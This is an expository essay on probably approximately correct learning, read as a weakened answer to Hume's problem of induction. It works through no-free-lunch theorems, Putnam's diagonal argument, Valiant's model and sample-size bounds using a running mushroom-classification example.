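# Probably approximately correct learning as a relaxation of the problem of induction

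## The problem of induction and the terms of learning theory

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical account of how a learner can get from examples to a general rule. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it remains one of the foundations of machine learning theory. Under a PAC guarantee, a learner given enough examples will probably find a rule that is approximately correct. "Approximately" means that the rule's error rate is at most a small number, ε, and "probably" means that there is at most a small chance, δ, that misleading examples will lead the learner to a rule with a higher error rate.

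The guarantee in PAC learning includes the hedges "probably" and "approximately" because it would be impossible without them. Philosophers knew a version of this impossibility long before computers existed, as the problem of induction. Induction here means any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no reasoning supports such inferences. PAC learning replaces the impossible demand with a weaker one and shows how to meet it, but it does not supply the support that Hume found missing. Researchers have since tried the same approach on other tasks, including inferring what a person wants from what that person does.

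### Hume's argument

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume uses bread as an example. We can see a loaf's colour and feel its consistency, but we cannot perceive what in it nourishes us. Bread that looked the same has nourished us before, and Hume grants that everybody concludes the next such loaf will too. He asks what reasoning leads to that conclusion.

The inference from observed to unobserved cases is missing a premise. Hume's *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), supplies the candidate: cases we have not experienced must resemble those we have, and the course of nature stays the same. Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle.

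1. Any inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes the uniformity principle.
2. An argument for the principle must be either demonstrative, like a proof in geometry, or probable, meaning that it draws on experience.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody could deny without contradiction. There is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. So no demonstrative argument will do.
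4. A probable argument is itself an inference from experience. By step 1 it presupposes the principle it is supposed to support, which Hume calls "going in a circle".
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves we have eaten to the next one.

These steps follow a reconstruction by the philosopher Leah Henderson. To reach the sceptical conclusion that inductive inferences are unjustified, Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* adds the premise that an inference with no such chain of reasoning behind it has no justification. Scholars disagree about whether Hume held this premise. Some read him as making a psychological claim, that habit rather than reason produces these inferences. Learning theory does not depend on settling that dispute, because the first five steps already contain the difficulty it has to address, which is that a method that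 goes beyond its data needs a premise the data do not supply.

Claiming only that the next loaf will *probably* nourish does not by itself solve the problem. In the *Treatise*, Hume argues that judgements of probability themselves rest on a presumed resemblance between what we have experienced and what we have not. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) asks why sampling 500 ravens and finding them all black should give us any grounds, "even probabilistic grounds", for expecting the 501st to be black. A probability can appear in the conclusion only if some assumption about probability appears among the premises. It therefore matters where the probabilities in PAC learning come from.

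### Justification from nothing, and reliability from assumptions

Two goals are easy to confuse here. The first is a justification of induction that assumes nothing about the world, which Hume's argument rules out. The second is a method, a list of assumptions, and a proof that the method is reliable whenever the assumptions hold.

A proof of this conditional kind is mathematical, so it is demonstrative reasoning in Hume's sense and is not circular. But it establishes only that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. Whether they hold in a particular wood or hospital is a matter of fact, so Hume's question arises again.

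The philosopher Kino Zhao draws a similar distinction in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* (2018). In the strongest form of the problem, no inductive rule is both well justified and free of assumptions. A weaker form, which learning theory addresses, is whether we can tell the inductive processes that yield knowledge from those that do not, assuming that some do.

Conditional proofs can be substantive, because people who agree on every assumption can still differ over method. Suppose one person picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data, and another picks the rule that makes the most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that learning theory can show the first policy to be better, relative to whatever assumptions the user has supplied. This result does not support the assumptions themselves,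 and philosophers disagree about whether it helps at all to answer Hume.

### Counting the rules that fit

A small example shows how to state the problem in the terms of learning theory. A forager wants to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones by three yes-or-no features: whether the cap has spots, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the mushroom smells pungent.

An *instance* is a case to be judged, here a mushroom described by its three features. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible instances. The *label* is the correct answer for an instance, poisonous or edible. Suppose that mushrooms with the same description always have the same label. Then an unknown rule, the *target function*, gives each instance its correct label. A rule assigns one of two labels to each of the eight instances, so the target function could be any of 2⁸ = 256 rules.

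The forager has mushrooms of six descriptions tested in a laboratory.

| Spots | Ring | Pungent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | edible |
| no | no | yes | poisonous |
| no | yes | no | edible |
| no | yes | yes | poisonous |
| yes | no | no | edible |
| yes | no | yes | poisonous |
| yes | yes | no | ? |
| yes | yes | yes | ? |

The six results eliminate 252 of the 256 rules. The remaining four, one for each way of filling in the last two rows, all fit the data perfectly. The most obvious is that a mushroom is poisonous exactly when it smells pungent. Another is that a mushroom is poisonous exactly when it smells pungent or has both spots and a ring.

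Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same calculation using an example about bowls of oatmeal. Whatever labels a learner predicts for the two unseen instances, both are correct under one of the four completions, exactly one is correct under two of them, and neither is correct under the remaining one.

In general, *k* unseen instances leave 2ᵏ ways to complete the table, all consistent with the observations. More data reduce *k* but do not help predict the label of any instance that remains unseen. Exactly half of the surviving rules label that instance poisonous and half label it edible, just as before the forager tested anything. With thirty features instead of three, there are more than a billion possible instances, so even a million tests would leave almost all of them unseen. This is step 3 of Hume's argument in a finite setting: no way of completing the table leads to a contradiction. The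 no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s build on the same counting.

To get any further, the learner has to exclude some rules before looking at the data. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner considers. Aaronson describes this class as typically a tiny part of the set of all possible functions.

Suppose the forager considers only rules that depend on at most one feature. There are eight such rules. Six use one of the three features to mark either the poisonous or the edible mushrooms, and two give every mushroom the same label. Only the rule that pungent mushrooms are poisonous fits the six results. *If* the target function belongs to this class, it follows by logic alone that, of the last two mushrooms, the mild one is edible and the pungent one is poisonous.

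The inference is now valid because it assumes that the target function lies in the class, but the six results do not entail that assumption. A forager who began with a different class, with the spots-and-ring rule but without the pungency rule, could conclude just as validly that the mild mushroom with spots and a ring is poisonous.

### Samples and error

The table treats all eight instances alike, but in a real wood some kinds of mushroom are common and others rare. Learning theory represents this with a probability distribution over instances, written *D*, which gives each kind's chance of being the next mushroom. The learner does not need to know *D*.

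The training cases form a *sample* of size *m*. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states the standard assumption that the sample is *i.i.d.*, or independently and identically distributed. "Independently" means that one draw has no influence on the next, and "identically" means that every draw comes from the same *D*. A forager who fills the basket from a single clump violates independence. If a forager learns in a spruce wood and then picks supper in a meadow, the new cases come from a different distribution.

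The *error* of a hypothesis *h* is the probability that it mislabels a new instance from *D*. If *f* is the target function, then

error(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

The learner cannot compute this number, since it depends on the unknown *D* and *f*, but it can compute the *training error*, the fraction of the sample that *h* mislabels. The two can differ greatly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine someone on a Pacific island learning to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. One possible hypothesis gives each papaya already tried its observed label and labels every other papaya bad. Its training error is zero, but its error is one half if half of the papayas on the island are tasty and colour and softness vary continuously, so that exact repeats never occur.

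(Features do not always settle the label, and two mushrooms of the same description may differ. To allow for this, the theory lets *D* range over pairs of instance and label. Error is then the chance that *h* gets the label of a random pair wrong.)

The i.i.d. assumption, which requires new cases to come from the same source as old ones, resembles an idea in Hume. Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that it already works as a kind of uniformity principle, although the problem of induction remains. In the mushroom table, adding the assumption rules out none of the four completions, because it concerns how mushrooms turn up and not which of them are poisonous.

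The assumption changes how much the open rows matter. Suppose the two untested kinds together make up 2 per cent of the mushrooms in the wood. Then every rule that fits the other six rows has an error of at most 0.02, whichever completion is true, because error is measured over all the mushrooms the forager may meet, including the familiar kinds. A large i.i.d. sample also gives the forager some protection against untested kinds being common, since a common kind would probably have turned up. "Approximately" refers to the small error that remains, and "probably" to the chance that the sample missed a common kind.

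### What a relaxation is

A *relaxation* is a weaker, achievable guarantee that replaces a provably impossible one. To construct one, a theorist states the impossible guarantee exactly, loosens it with parameters that can be set as strictly as desired, and works out what each setting requires.

No learning method can always recover the target function exactly from a finite sample. One obstacle is that the sample may be unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that even if 70 per cent of the papayas on an island are tasty, there is some chance that every papaya in the sample is bad. For ten papayas that chance is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, and it stays above zero for any finite sample. The parameter δ sets how large a chance of an unrepresentative sample to tolerate. The other obstacle is that even a representative sample tends to miss rare instances, and a rule that fits everything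 in the sample may be wrong about them. The parameter ε sets how much of this error to tolerate.

If one kind of mushroom makes up a fraction *q* of the mushrooms in a wood, the chance that *m* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᵐ. Reducing this chance to δ takes roughly (1/*q*) × ln(1/δ) draws, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a rarer kind or a smaller δ requires more examples.

| Share of the wood (*q*) | Tolerated chance of missing it (δ) | Draws needed |
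|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 90 |
| 2.5% | 1% | 182 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 180 |
| 5% | 0 | no finite number |

Halving *q* doubles the number of examples required. With about the same number of extra examples, the forager could instead make the chance of failure a hundred times smaller. Aaronson reports that the same pattern holds for PAC learning in general. The required sample grows in inverse proportion to ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, and no finite sample can guarantee ε = 0 or δ = 0. The learner also chooses the hypothesis class. A larger class is more likely to contain the target function, but it generally takes more examples to get the same guarantee.

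PAC learning is not the only way to relax the demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an older tradition that keeps exact truth as the goal but sets no deadline for reaching it. An ornithologist conjectures that all ravens are black and holds to this until a raven of another colour appears. If one appears, the ornithologist switches to the right answer, and if none does, the conjecture was right about everything observed. Either way, the method eventually settles on the correct answer. A colleague who refuses to generalise never reaches it if all ravens are black. Under this approach, the sceptic is still right that the next raven could be white, and the ornithologist has no way to tell when the inquiry has reached the truth.

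A PAC guarantee is more useful to the forager, who must eventually decide what to eat, because it fixes the number of examples in advance and gives an error rate for the resulting rule. But an error rate of 2 per cent is high if a mistake means eating something poisonous. The parameter ε limits how often the rule is wrong, regardless of how harmful each mistake is.

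## Why no method can learn every function

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert used the kind of counting in the mushroom table to prove a theorem about all learners. The name "no-free-lunch theorem" now covers two different results. Wolpert's theorem is about a learner's average performance over all target functions, while the one in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* is about its worst-case performance. A serious objection to the averaging theorem does not affect the worst-case theorem.

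### The average over all functions

A *learner* is any fixed procedure that takes a labelled sample and returns a rule. Wolpert scores the rule by its *off-training-set error*, which is the probability that the rule mislabels an instance, given that the instance is not in the sample. Remembering the sample's labels therefore does not lower this error.

If there are finitely many instances, two labels, and fewer training examples than instances, then every learner has the same average performance on the instances it hasn't seen. For any distribution over instances, its expected off-training-set error, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight, is exactly 1/2.

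The proof uses the same argument as the mushroom table. Whichever label the learner predicts for an unseen instance, it is wrong under half of the functions that agree with the sample. This holds for any method, so a learner that extends the patterns in its data has the same average error on unseen instances, taken over all functions, as one that reverses them. If one learner does better than another on some functions, it does worse by the same total amount on the rest.

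Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. In the simplest version, a scientist holds back part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and keeps the method that makes the fewest mistakes on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that makes the most mistakes. The theorem implies that the two policies do equally well on average. Wolpert grants that functions on which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to construct and that scientists would hardly choose it, but thinks their preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to formalise.

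Suppose the forager records ten yes-or-no features instead of three. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, all equally common in the wood, and the laboratory labels 500 of them. The learner remembers all 500 labels.

| Inputs | Number | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 500 | 0 |
| Unseen | 524 | 262 |
| All | 1,024 | 262 |

The average error over all inputs is 262/1,024, or about 26 per cent. The whole improvement on 50 per cent comes from memory. (If the forager drew 500 mushrooms at random, repeats would leave only about 396 different inputs, and the average error would be about 31 per cent.)

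For most functions, the error is close to this average. With a fixed learner and a fixed set of 500 inputs, the number of errors across functions has the same distribution as the number of heads in 524 tosses of a fair coin. The error is between 22 and 29 per cent for more than 99 per cent of functions, and below 5 per cent for fewer than one function in 10⁸⁰.

Memorizing examples also helps less as the number of features grows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider 40 yes-or-no features with every combination equally likely. Even after a million examples, a learner's expected error over all instances differs from its expected error over unseen ones by less than about one in a million.

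### The objection to equal weights

Giving every function equal weight is equivalent to assuming that an independent fair coin flip decided the label of each instance. Under that assumption, 500 labels carry no information about the 501st, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well. The computer scientists Rao, Gordon and Spears objected in 1995 that the assumption describes a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

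The forager's restricted class would be of little use in such a world. With ten features, there are 22 rules that depend on at most one feature. If coin tosses decided the labels, the best of the 22 would typically have an error of about 47 per cent and the worst about 53 per cent. Picking the rule that fits the data best would gain almost nothing over picking the one that fits worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this observation to reconcile Wolpert's theorem with the positive results of learning theory. With enough data, the best-fitting rule in a small class comes close to the best rule in the class, but under equal weights the best rule is hardly better than guessing.

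Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution to prove theorems and does not advocate it. Evidence that the real world is not uniform is not enough to choose a learner, since different non-uniform distributions favour different learners. He also proves a theorem that averages over distributions on functions instead of over functions. If one learner does better than another under some of these distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

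Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the higher-level average needs weights too, so the same objection applies again. They also ask what a probability over target functions means. The choice of equal weights needs a defence if this probability is a degree of belief. If it is a physical chance, someone has to explain what kind of chance process generates learning problems, and they find no full account of this in Wolpert's work.

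This objection defeats the claim that all learners are equivalent, because the claim depends on weights that nobody has justified. But the objection does not favour any particular learner. A forager who rejects equal weights still needs a reason to think the chosen learner can find the rule in this wood.

### A worst case for every learner

The textbook theorem needs no weights. Take any learner for a two-label task, and any sample size *m* smaller than half the number of possible instances. Then there is a distribution *D* for which both of the following hold:

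- Some rule has an error of zero.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the choice of sample, the learner returns a rule with an error of at least 1/8.

The proof, in outline, follows lecture notes by Sutherland (2024), *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*.

1. Choose 2*m* instances. Let *D* make them equally likely and give every other instance probability zero.
2. Toss a fair coin for the label of each of the 2*m* instances. A sample of size *m* covers at most half of them, so a new instance is unseen with probability at least 1/2. The label of an unseen instance is independent of everything the learner has been given, so the learner gets it wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all labellings, the expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
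3. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, then the expected error is at least 1/4 for at least one particular labelling. Make that labelling the target function. It is itself a rule with zero error.
4. Let *p* be the probability that the sample leads the learner to an error of 1/8 or more. The error is never above 1, and in the remaining cases it is below 1/8, so the expected error is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, *p* must be at least 1/7.

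Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a version of the theorem that a computer has checked line by line.

The coin tosses in step 2 only show that a bad labelling exists. The proof assumes nothing about how often such labellings occur in nature, so the objection to equal weights does not apply to it. The objection also does not apply to part of Wolpert's result. If a learner's average off-training-set error is 1/2, then its error is at least 1/2 for some function, and another learner that always returns that function makes no mistakes on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend the weaker reading that every learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This does not imply that all learners are equally good.

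In the theorem, the learner and the sample size are chosen first, and the bad distribution depends on both. Sutherland points out that there may be no single distribution on which the learner fails at every sample size. With more data, the learner may succeed on one bad distribution, but there is then another on which it fails at the new sample size.

The theorem shows why tolerating a small ε and δ is not enough to make every function learnable. Suppose the forager with ten features and 500 tests will accept an error of 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it. Since 500 is less than half of the 1,024 possible instances, the theorem applies, and no learner can guarantee this for every target function and distribution. With thirty features, the theorem still applies at 500 million examples. If there are infinitely many possible instances, no finite sample is large enough for the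 guarantee.

In the earlier mushroom example, the untested kinds were rare enough for the error allowance ε to cover them. In the proof, the distribution is spread so widely that at least half of its probability always falls on instances the learner has not seen. To get a guarantee from a sample much smaller than the domain, the forager must also give up on learning every function.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

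The functions in these proofs can be completely irregular, and the samples are finite. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that even with unlimited data, no computable learner can learn every pattern that a computer program could generate.

Putnam was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. The machine reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new symbol, gives a probability that it will be 1. In simplified form, Putnam's two conditions were that on every computable sequence the machine must, from some point onwards, give the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, and that the machine must itself be computable.

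No machine meets both conditions. Sterkenburg sets out the proof, which logicians call a diagonal argument, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. For any computable machine, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we compute the machine's probability for a 1, and write 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the machine is, yet the machine never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2.

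Laplace's rule, for example, gives the next symbol a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being 1 after *n* symbols of which *k* were 1s. This probability starts at 1/2, so the defeating sequence begins with 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the next symbol is 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The result is 101010…, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns because it counts symbols and ignores their order. A programmer could easily extend the machine to predict this pattern, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved machine. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

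Carnap replied that he would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. One of Putnam's examples was a law that objects at prime-numbered positions are red, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. This restriction may be sensible, but it limits the hypothesis class, so Carnap could no longer claim that his method was universal.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping that claim by taking a weighted average of all computable predictors. This average learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this does not contradict Putnam, because no program can list all the computable predictors, so the average is not itself computable. Leonid Levin later reworked the proposal so that a program can approximate the required probabilities from below, though it cannot determine how close its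 approximations are. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and a program may not be able to approximate that ratio even in this way. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument still applies.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found a related conflict when a learner assigns probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. On one leading approach, every arithmetical truth gets probability 1. If arithmetic could define these probabilities, it could also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Their most natural weakening of the approach allows probabilities that arithmetic can define, but still none that a computer can calculate.

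### How rare success is

Putnam's argument produces one failure for each machine but doesn't show how common failures are. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), the philosopher Gordon Belot compares failures with successes without weighting them. In the simplest case, the learner predicts each symbol outright and succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point onwards.

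Every learner, computable or not, succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that a numbered list could include them all, and fails on uncountably many, too many for any such list. Once a learner has made its last mistake on a sequence, its predictions generate the rest. The finite stretch up to that point therefore determines the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite stretches.

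There is also no best learner. Reversing all of a learner's predictions gives a second learner that fails on every sequence the first one learns. Any learner can also be improved. Given a countable list of further sequences, Belot builds a learner that succeeds on all of them and on everything the original could learn. The new learner does this by switching between two strategies after each mistake. So some learners are strictly better than others in this setting, contrary to the claim that all are equivalent.

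Relaxing the standard of success helps only a little. If a learner may make infinitely many mistakes as long as their frequency falls to zero, it succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form what topologists call a *meagre* set. The idea can be illustrated with a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many symbols as they like. The first player wants the learner to succeed on the resulting sequence, and the second wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding enough wrongly predicted symbols on each turn to bring the learner's overall rate of mistakes back up to one half. Belot proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities, and for computable learners facing computable sequences.

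However, every probability distribution over sequences assigns probability 1 to some meagre set. A learner that succeeds on only a meagre set of sequences could therefore still be certain to succeed, if the world produced only sequences in that set. Belot's results show how demanding the task is when nothing restricts the sequences, but they do not give the chance of failure in any actual setting.

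With strong enough assumptions, the task becomes easy. If we assume that each symbol comes from tossing the same biased coin, the learner only has to estimate the bias. Laplace's rule could not learn to alternate between 1 and 0, but here its forecasts converge to the coin's true bias with probability 1.

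## What probably approximately correct learning guarantees

Laplace's rule does well on tosses of a biased coin because assuming that the source is a biased coin settles almost everything about it in advance. PAC learning assumes less and allows any distribution *D*, but the basic form of the guarantee requires the target function to belong to a class chosen beforehand.

### Valiant's original model

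*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) discusses skills that people have but cannot explain, such as recognising a table. Nobody can write out the program for such a skill, so a machine has to acquire it without being explicitly programmed, which is how Valiant defined learning. He required a proof that a learning machine could learn every rule in some class, and the class had to be rich enough to represent general knowledge. The machine also had to finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

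Valiant's learner has two sources of information. A routine called EXAMPLES returns a random positive example, which for the forager could be an edible mushroom, with each kind appearing as often as it does in nature. A routine called ORACLE returns whether a mushroom the learner describes is edible. The oracle could be a human expert or a database of past observations. Valiant did not let the teacher choose the sequence of examples, because a teacher could then spell out the program in binary, using two agreed examples as 0 and 1.

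A single number, *h*, controls both error and confidence. With probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, the learner must produce a rule that rejects at most a fraction 1/*h* of the positive examples and never accepts a negative one. If *h* = 100, the forager has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting a rule that rejects at most 1 per cent of the edible mushrooms and accepts no poisonous ones. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

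The paper proves that three classes of Boolean expressions, which combine yes-or-no features using "and", "or" and "not", are learnable in this sense.

| Class | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-CNF: several conditions must all hold, each an "or" of at most *k* features or their absences | (ring or no spots) and (not pungent) | random examples |
| Monotone DNF: at least one of several combinations must be present, and no feature is negated | (spots and ring) or (pungent) | random examples and the oracle |
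| Expressions that use each feature at most once | (spots or ring) and (pungent) | more powerful oracles only |

The learner can recover the expression exactly with the more powerful oracles, but only approximately from random examples. Valiant uses an urn to explain why learning from random examples works. The urn contains marbles of *S* types in unknown proportions, and we want a sample whose types account for all but 1 per cent of the marbles. As long as the missing types make up at least 1 per cent of the urn, each draw has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a new type, and this can happen only *S* times. Valiant proves that 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) draws are enough, whatever the proportions. For ten types and *h* = 100, that is about 2,920 draws. The learners for the first two classes work the same way. Each example either agrees with the current rule or forces a correction, and the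 number of possible corrections is limited, so frequent errors would soon exhaust them.

The name came later, and Sterkenburg traces it to Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), which used the term "pac-identification" and separate parameters for error and confidence. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight during a period when officers search every traveller. If the official may be wrong about 20 per cent of travellers, and the service wants to be 98 per cent sure that one training period is enough, then ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

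### The modern definition

Today's standard definition drops the oracle and gives the learner both positive and negative examples. A hypothesis class *H* is PAC learnable if

- there are a learner and a function *m*(ε, δ) such that,
- for every ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution *D* over instances,
- and for every target function *f* in *H*,
- when the learner receives at least *m*(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from *D* with labels from *f*, it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε.

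The definition fixes the learner and the sample size before the distribution and the target function, so one sample size has to work for all of them. If the sample size could depend on *D*, the definition would be much easier to meet. As *Understanding Machine Learning* points out, a learner that only memorises would then succeed on every function, as long as all the instances could be put in a numbered list. For any particular distribution, some number of draws will cover nearly all of the probability, but a forager who does not know the distribution cannot work out that number.

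The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the sample, so δ limits how often the method would produce a bad rule if the forager repeated the procedure with new samples. The definition puts no probabilities on target functions, so it avoids the objection to Wolpert's equal weights. For the same reason, δ is not the probability that the rule the forager ends up with is bad.

This is the *realizable* form of the definition, which assumes that *H* contains a perfect rule. In the *agnostic* form, *D* is a distribution over pairs of instance and label, and the learner only has to come close to the best rule available:

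error(*h*) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in *H*) + ε.

The agnostic guarantee holds even for a badly chosen class, but it may then be of little use. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous exactly when it has spots or a ring but not both, and all eight descriptions are equally common. Every rule that depends on at most one feature is then wrong half the time. A learner restricted to those rules meets the agnostic guarantee even though its error is 50 per cent.

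Neither form limits computing time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) includes a time limit in the definition for both the learner and the rule, since a rule that takes years to apply is useless. Whether a learner can be fast is a separate question from how many examples it needs.

### The bound for a finite class

If *H* is finite and contains the target function, it is enough for the learner to return any rule in *H* that fits the whole sample. The proof takes only a few lines. This version follows Angluin and Laird, who credit the result to Anselm Blumer and colleagues.

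1. Call a rule *bad* if its error is above ε. On one random instance, a bad rule gives the correct label with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The draws are independent, so a given bad rule labels all *m* instances correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. This is at most exp(−ε*m*), where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*.
4. There are at most |*H*| bad rules. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the *union bound*). So the chance that any bad rule fits the whole sample is at most |*H*| exp(−ε*m*).
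5. Require this to be at most δ, take logarithms and rearrange:

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, the probability that no bad rule fits the sample is at least 1 − δ. The target function always fits, so the learner always has a rule to return. If no bad rule fits, the returned rule has an error of at most ε.

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.05, doubling the number of rules adds just 14 examples. Very large classes are therefore affordable. A *conjunction* accepts an instance only if it meets every condition on a list, such as "no spots and not pungent". With 20 features, the list can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it, which makes 3²⁰ conjunctions. A contradictory list such as "spots and no spots" accepts nothing and adds one more rule. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is

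(21.97 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 499.4,

so 500 examples are enough.

| Rules considered | Number of rules | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on at most one of 10 features | 22 | 122 |
| Conjunctions of 20 features | 3,486,784,402 | 500 |
| All functions of 20 features | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

The 500 examples cover fewer than one in 2,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the learner is generalising. For the class of all functions, the bound is nearly 14 times the number of inputs. This bound isn't tight. If all inputs are equally common, about 3.15 million random draws cover more than 95 per cent of them, and memorising would be enough. Still, the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learner needs at least 524,288 examples, half the number of inputs, for this ε and δ.

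What Servedio calls the elimination algorithm finds a conjunction that fits the sample much faster than checking all 3.5 billion one at a time. It is the simplest case of Valiant's method for *k*-CNF. The forager starts with a rule that contains every possible requirement for an edible mushroom: spots, no spots, ring, no ring, pungent and not pungent. For each edible mushroom in the sample, the forager strikes out the requirements that mushroom fails to meet. Nothing is struck out for the poisonous ones. In the laboratory table, the edible mushroom with none of the features rules out "spots", "ring" and "pungent". The one with only a ring rules out "no ring", and the one with only spots rules out "no spots", which leaves "not pungent".

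This method never removes a condition that the target requires, because every edible mushroom meets that condition. The learned rule is therefore always at least as strict as the target, and its only possible mistake is to reject an edible mushroom. If the target really is a conjunction and all the labels are right, none of the tolerated 5 per cent of errors will be fatal to the forager.

A single wrong label can undo this. If the laboratory reports a pungent mushroom as edible, the forager permanently strikes out "not pungent". Angluin and Laird consider labels that are wrong independently and at random, at a rate below one half, and show that the learner should return the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are wrong. The target then disagrees with 10 per cent of them on average, while a rule with an error of 5 per cent disagrees with 14 per cent.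 With enough examples, the learner can detect the difference, but Angluin and Laird's bound for the conjunctions rises from 500 examples to about 32,000. The difference shrinks to zero as the noise rate approaches one half.

Agnostic learning is expensive for a similar reason. When no rule is perfect, one mistake is not enough to eliminate a rule, and the learner has to compare error rates. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding bounds the chance that a fixed rule's training error is more than ε/2 away from its true error by 2 exp(−*m*ε²/2). Adding this up over the class gives

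*m* ≥ 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ) / ε².

With that many examples, every rule's training error is probably within ε/2 of its true error, so the rule with the lowest training error has a true error at most ε above the lowest in the class. For the conjunctions, this takes 20,529 examples. Infinite classes need a different measure of size, the VC dimension, because their ln |*H*| is infinite.

### What fails without each part

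The guarantee has four main parts: the error allowance ε, the failure allowance δ, the restricted class, and the shared distribution of training and new cases. Servedio gives reasons for each, which the small counterexamples below illustrate. Most of these examples use two rules about which mushrooms are edible. The strict rule accepts only mushrooms with no spots and no pungent smell. The lenient rule accepts every mushroom without a pungent smell, so the rules disagree only about spotted mushrooms that are not pungent.

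ε can't be zero, even for a class of just these two rules, because the instances that distinguish them may be rare. If one mushroom in 100,000 is mild and spotted, 1,000 draws will miss them all with a probability of about 99 per cent, and the data will be the same whichever rule is true. No fixed sample size solves this, because these mushrooms could be rarer in another wood. But at ε = δ = 0.05, 59 draws are enough to choose between the two rules in any wood.

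δ cannot be zero either, for the same reason as with the papayas. Even if half the mushrooms are mild and spotted, ten draws will miss all of them about once in a thousand attempts. But the forager can make δ tiny with little extra effort. Servedio describes a general method of running the learner several times on separate samples, with a slightly stricter ε, and keeping the rule that does best on fresh examples. If each run fails with probability 0.1, three runs all fail with probability 0.001. The forager could still choose a bad rule if the fresh examples are unrepresentative, but a modest number of them makes that unlikely.

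Without a restricted class, a learner that returns any rule fitting the sample might return one that only memorises it, like the rule in the papaya example. The finite-class proof fails at the union bound because there are so many bad rules that their small probabilities of fitting the sample add up to far more than 1. Choosing more cleverly among the fitting rules would not restore the guarantee, since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learner.

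The learner also has to choose the class before seeing the sample. For a class with only one rule, the bound is 60 examples. If the class could be chosen afterwards, the forager could look at 60 labels, define a class containing only the rule that memorises them, and claim an error of at most 5 per cent. The proof does not cover this case, because it bounds the chance that a rule fixed in advance fits the labels by luck, and a rule built from the labels is certain to fit them.

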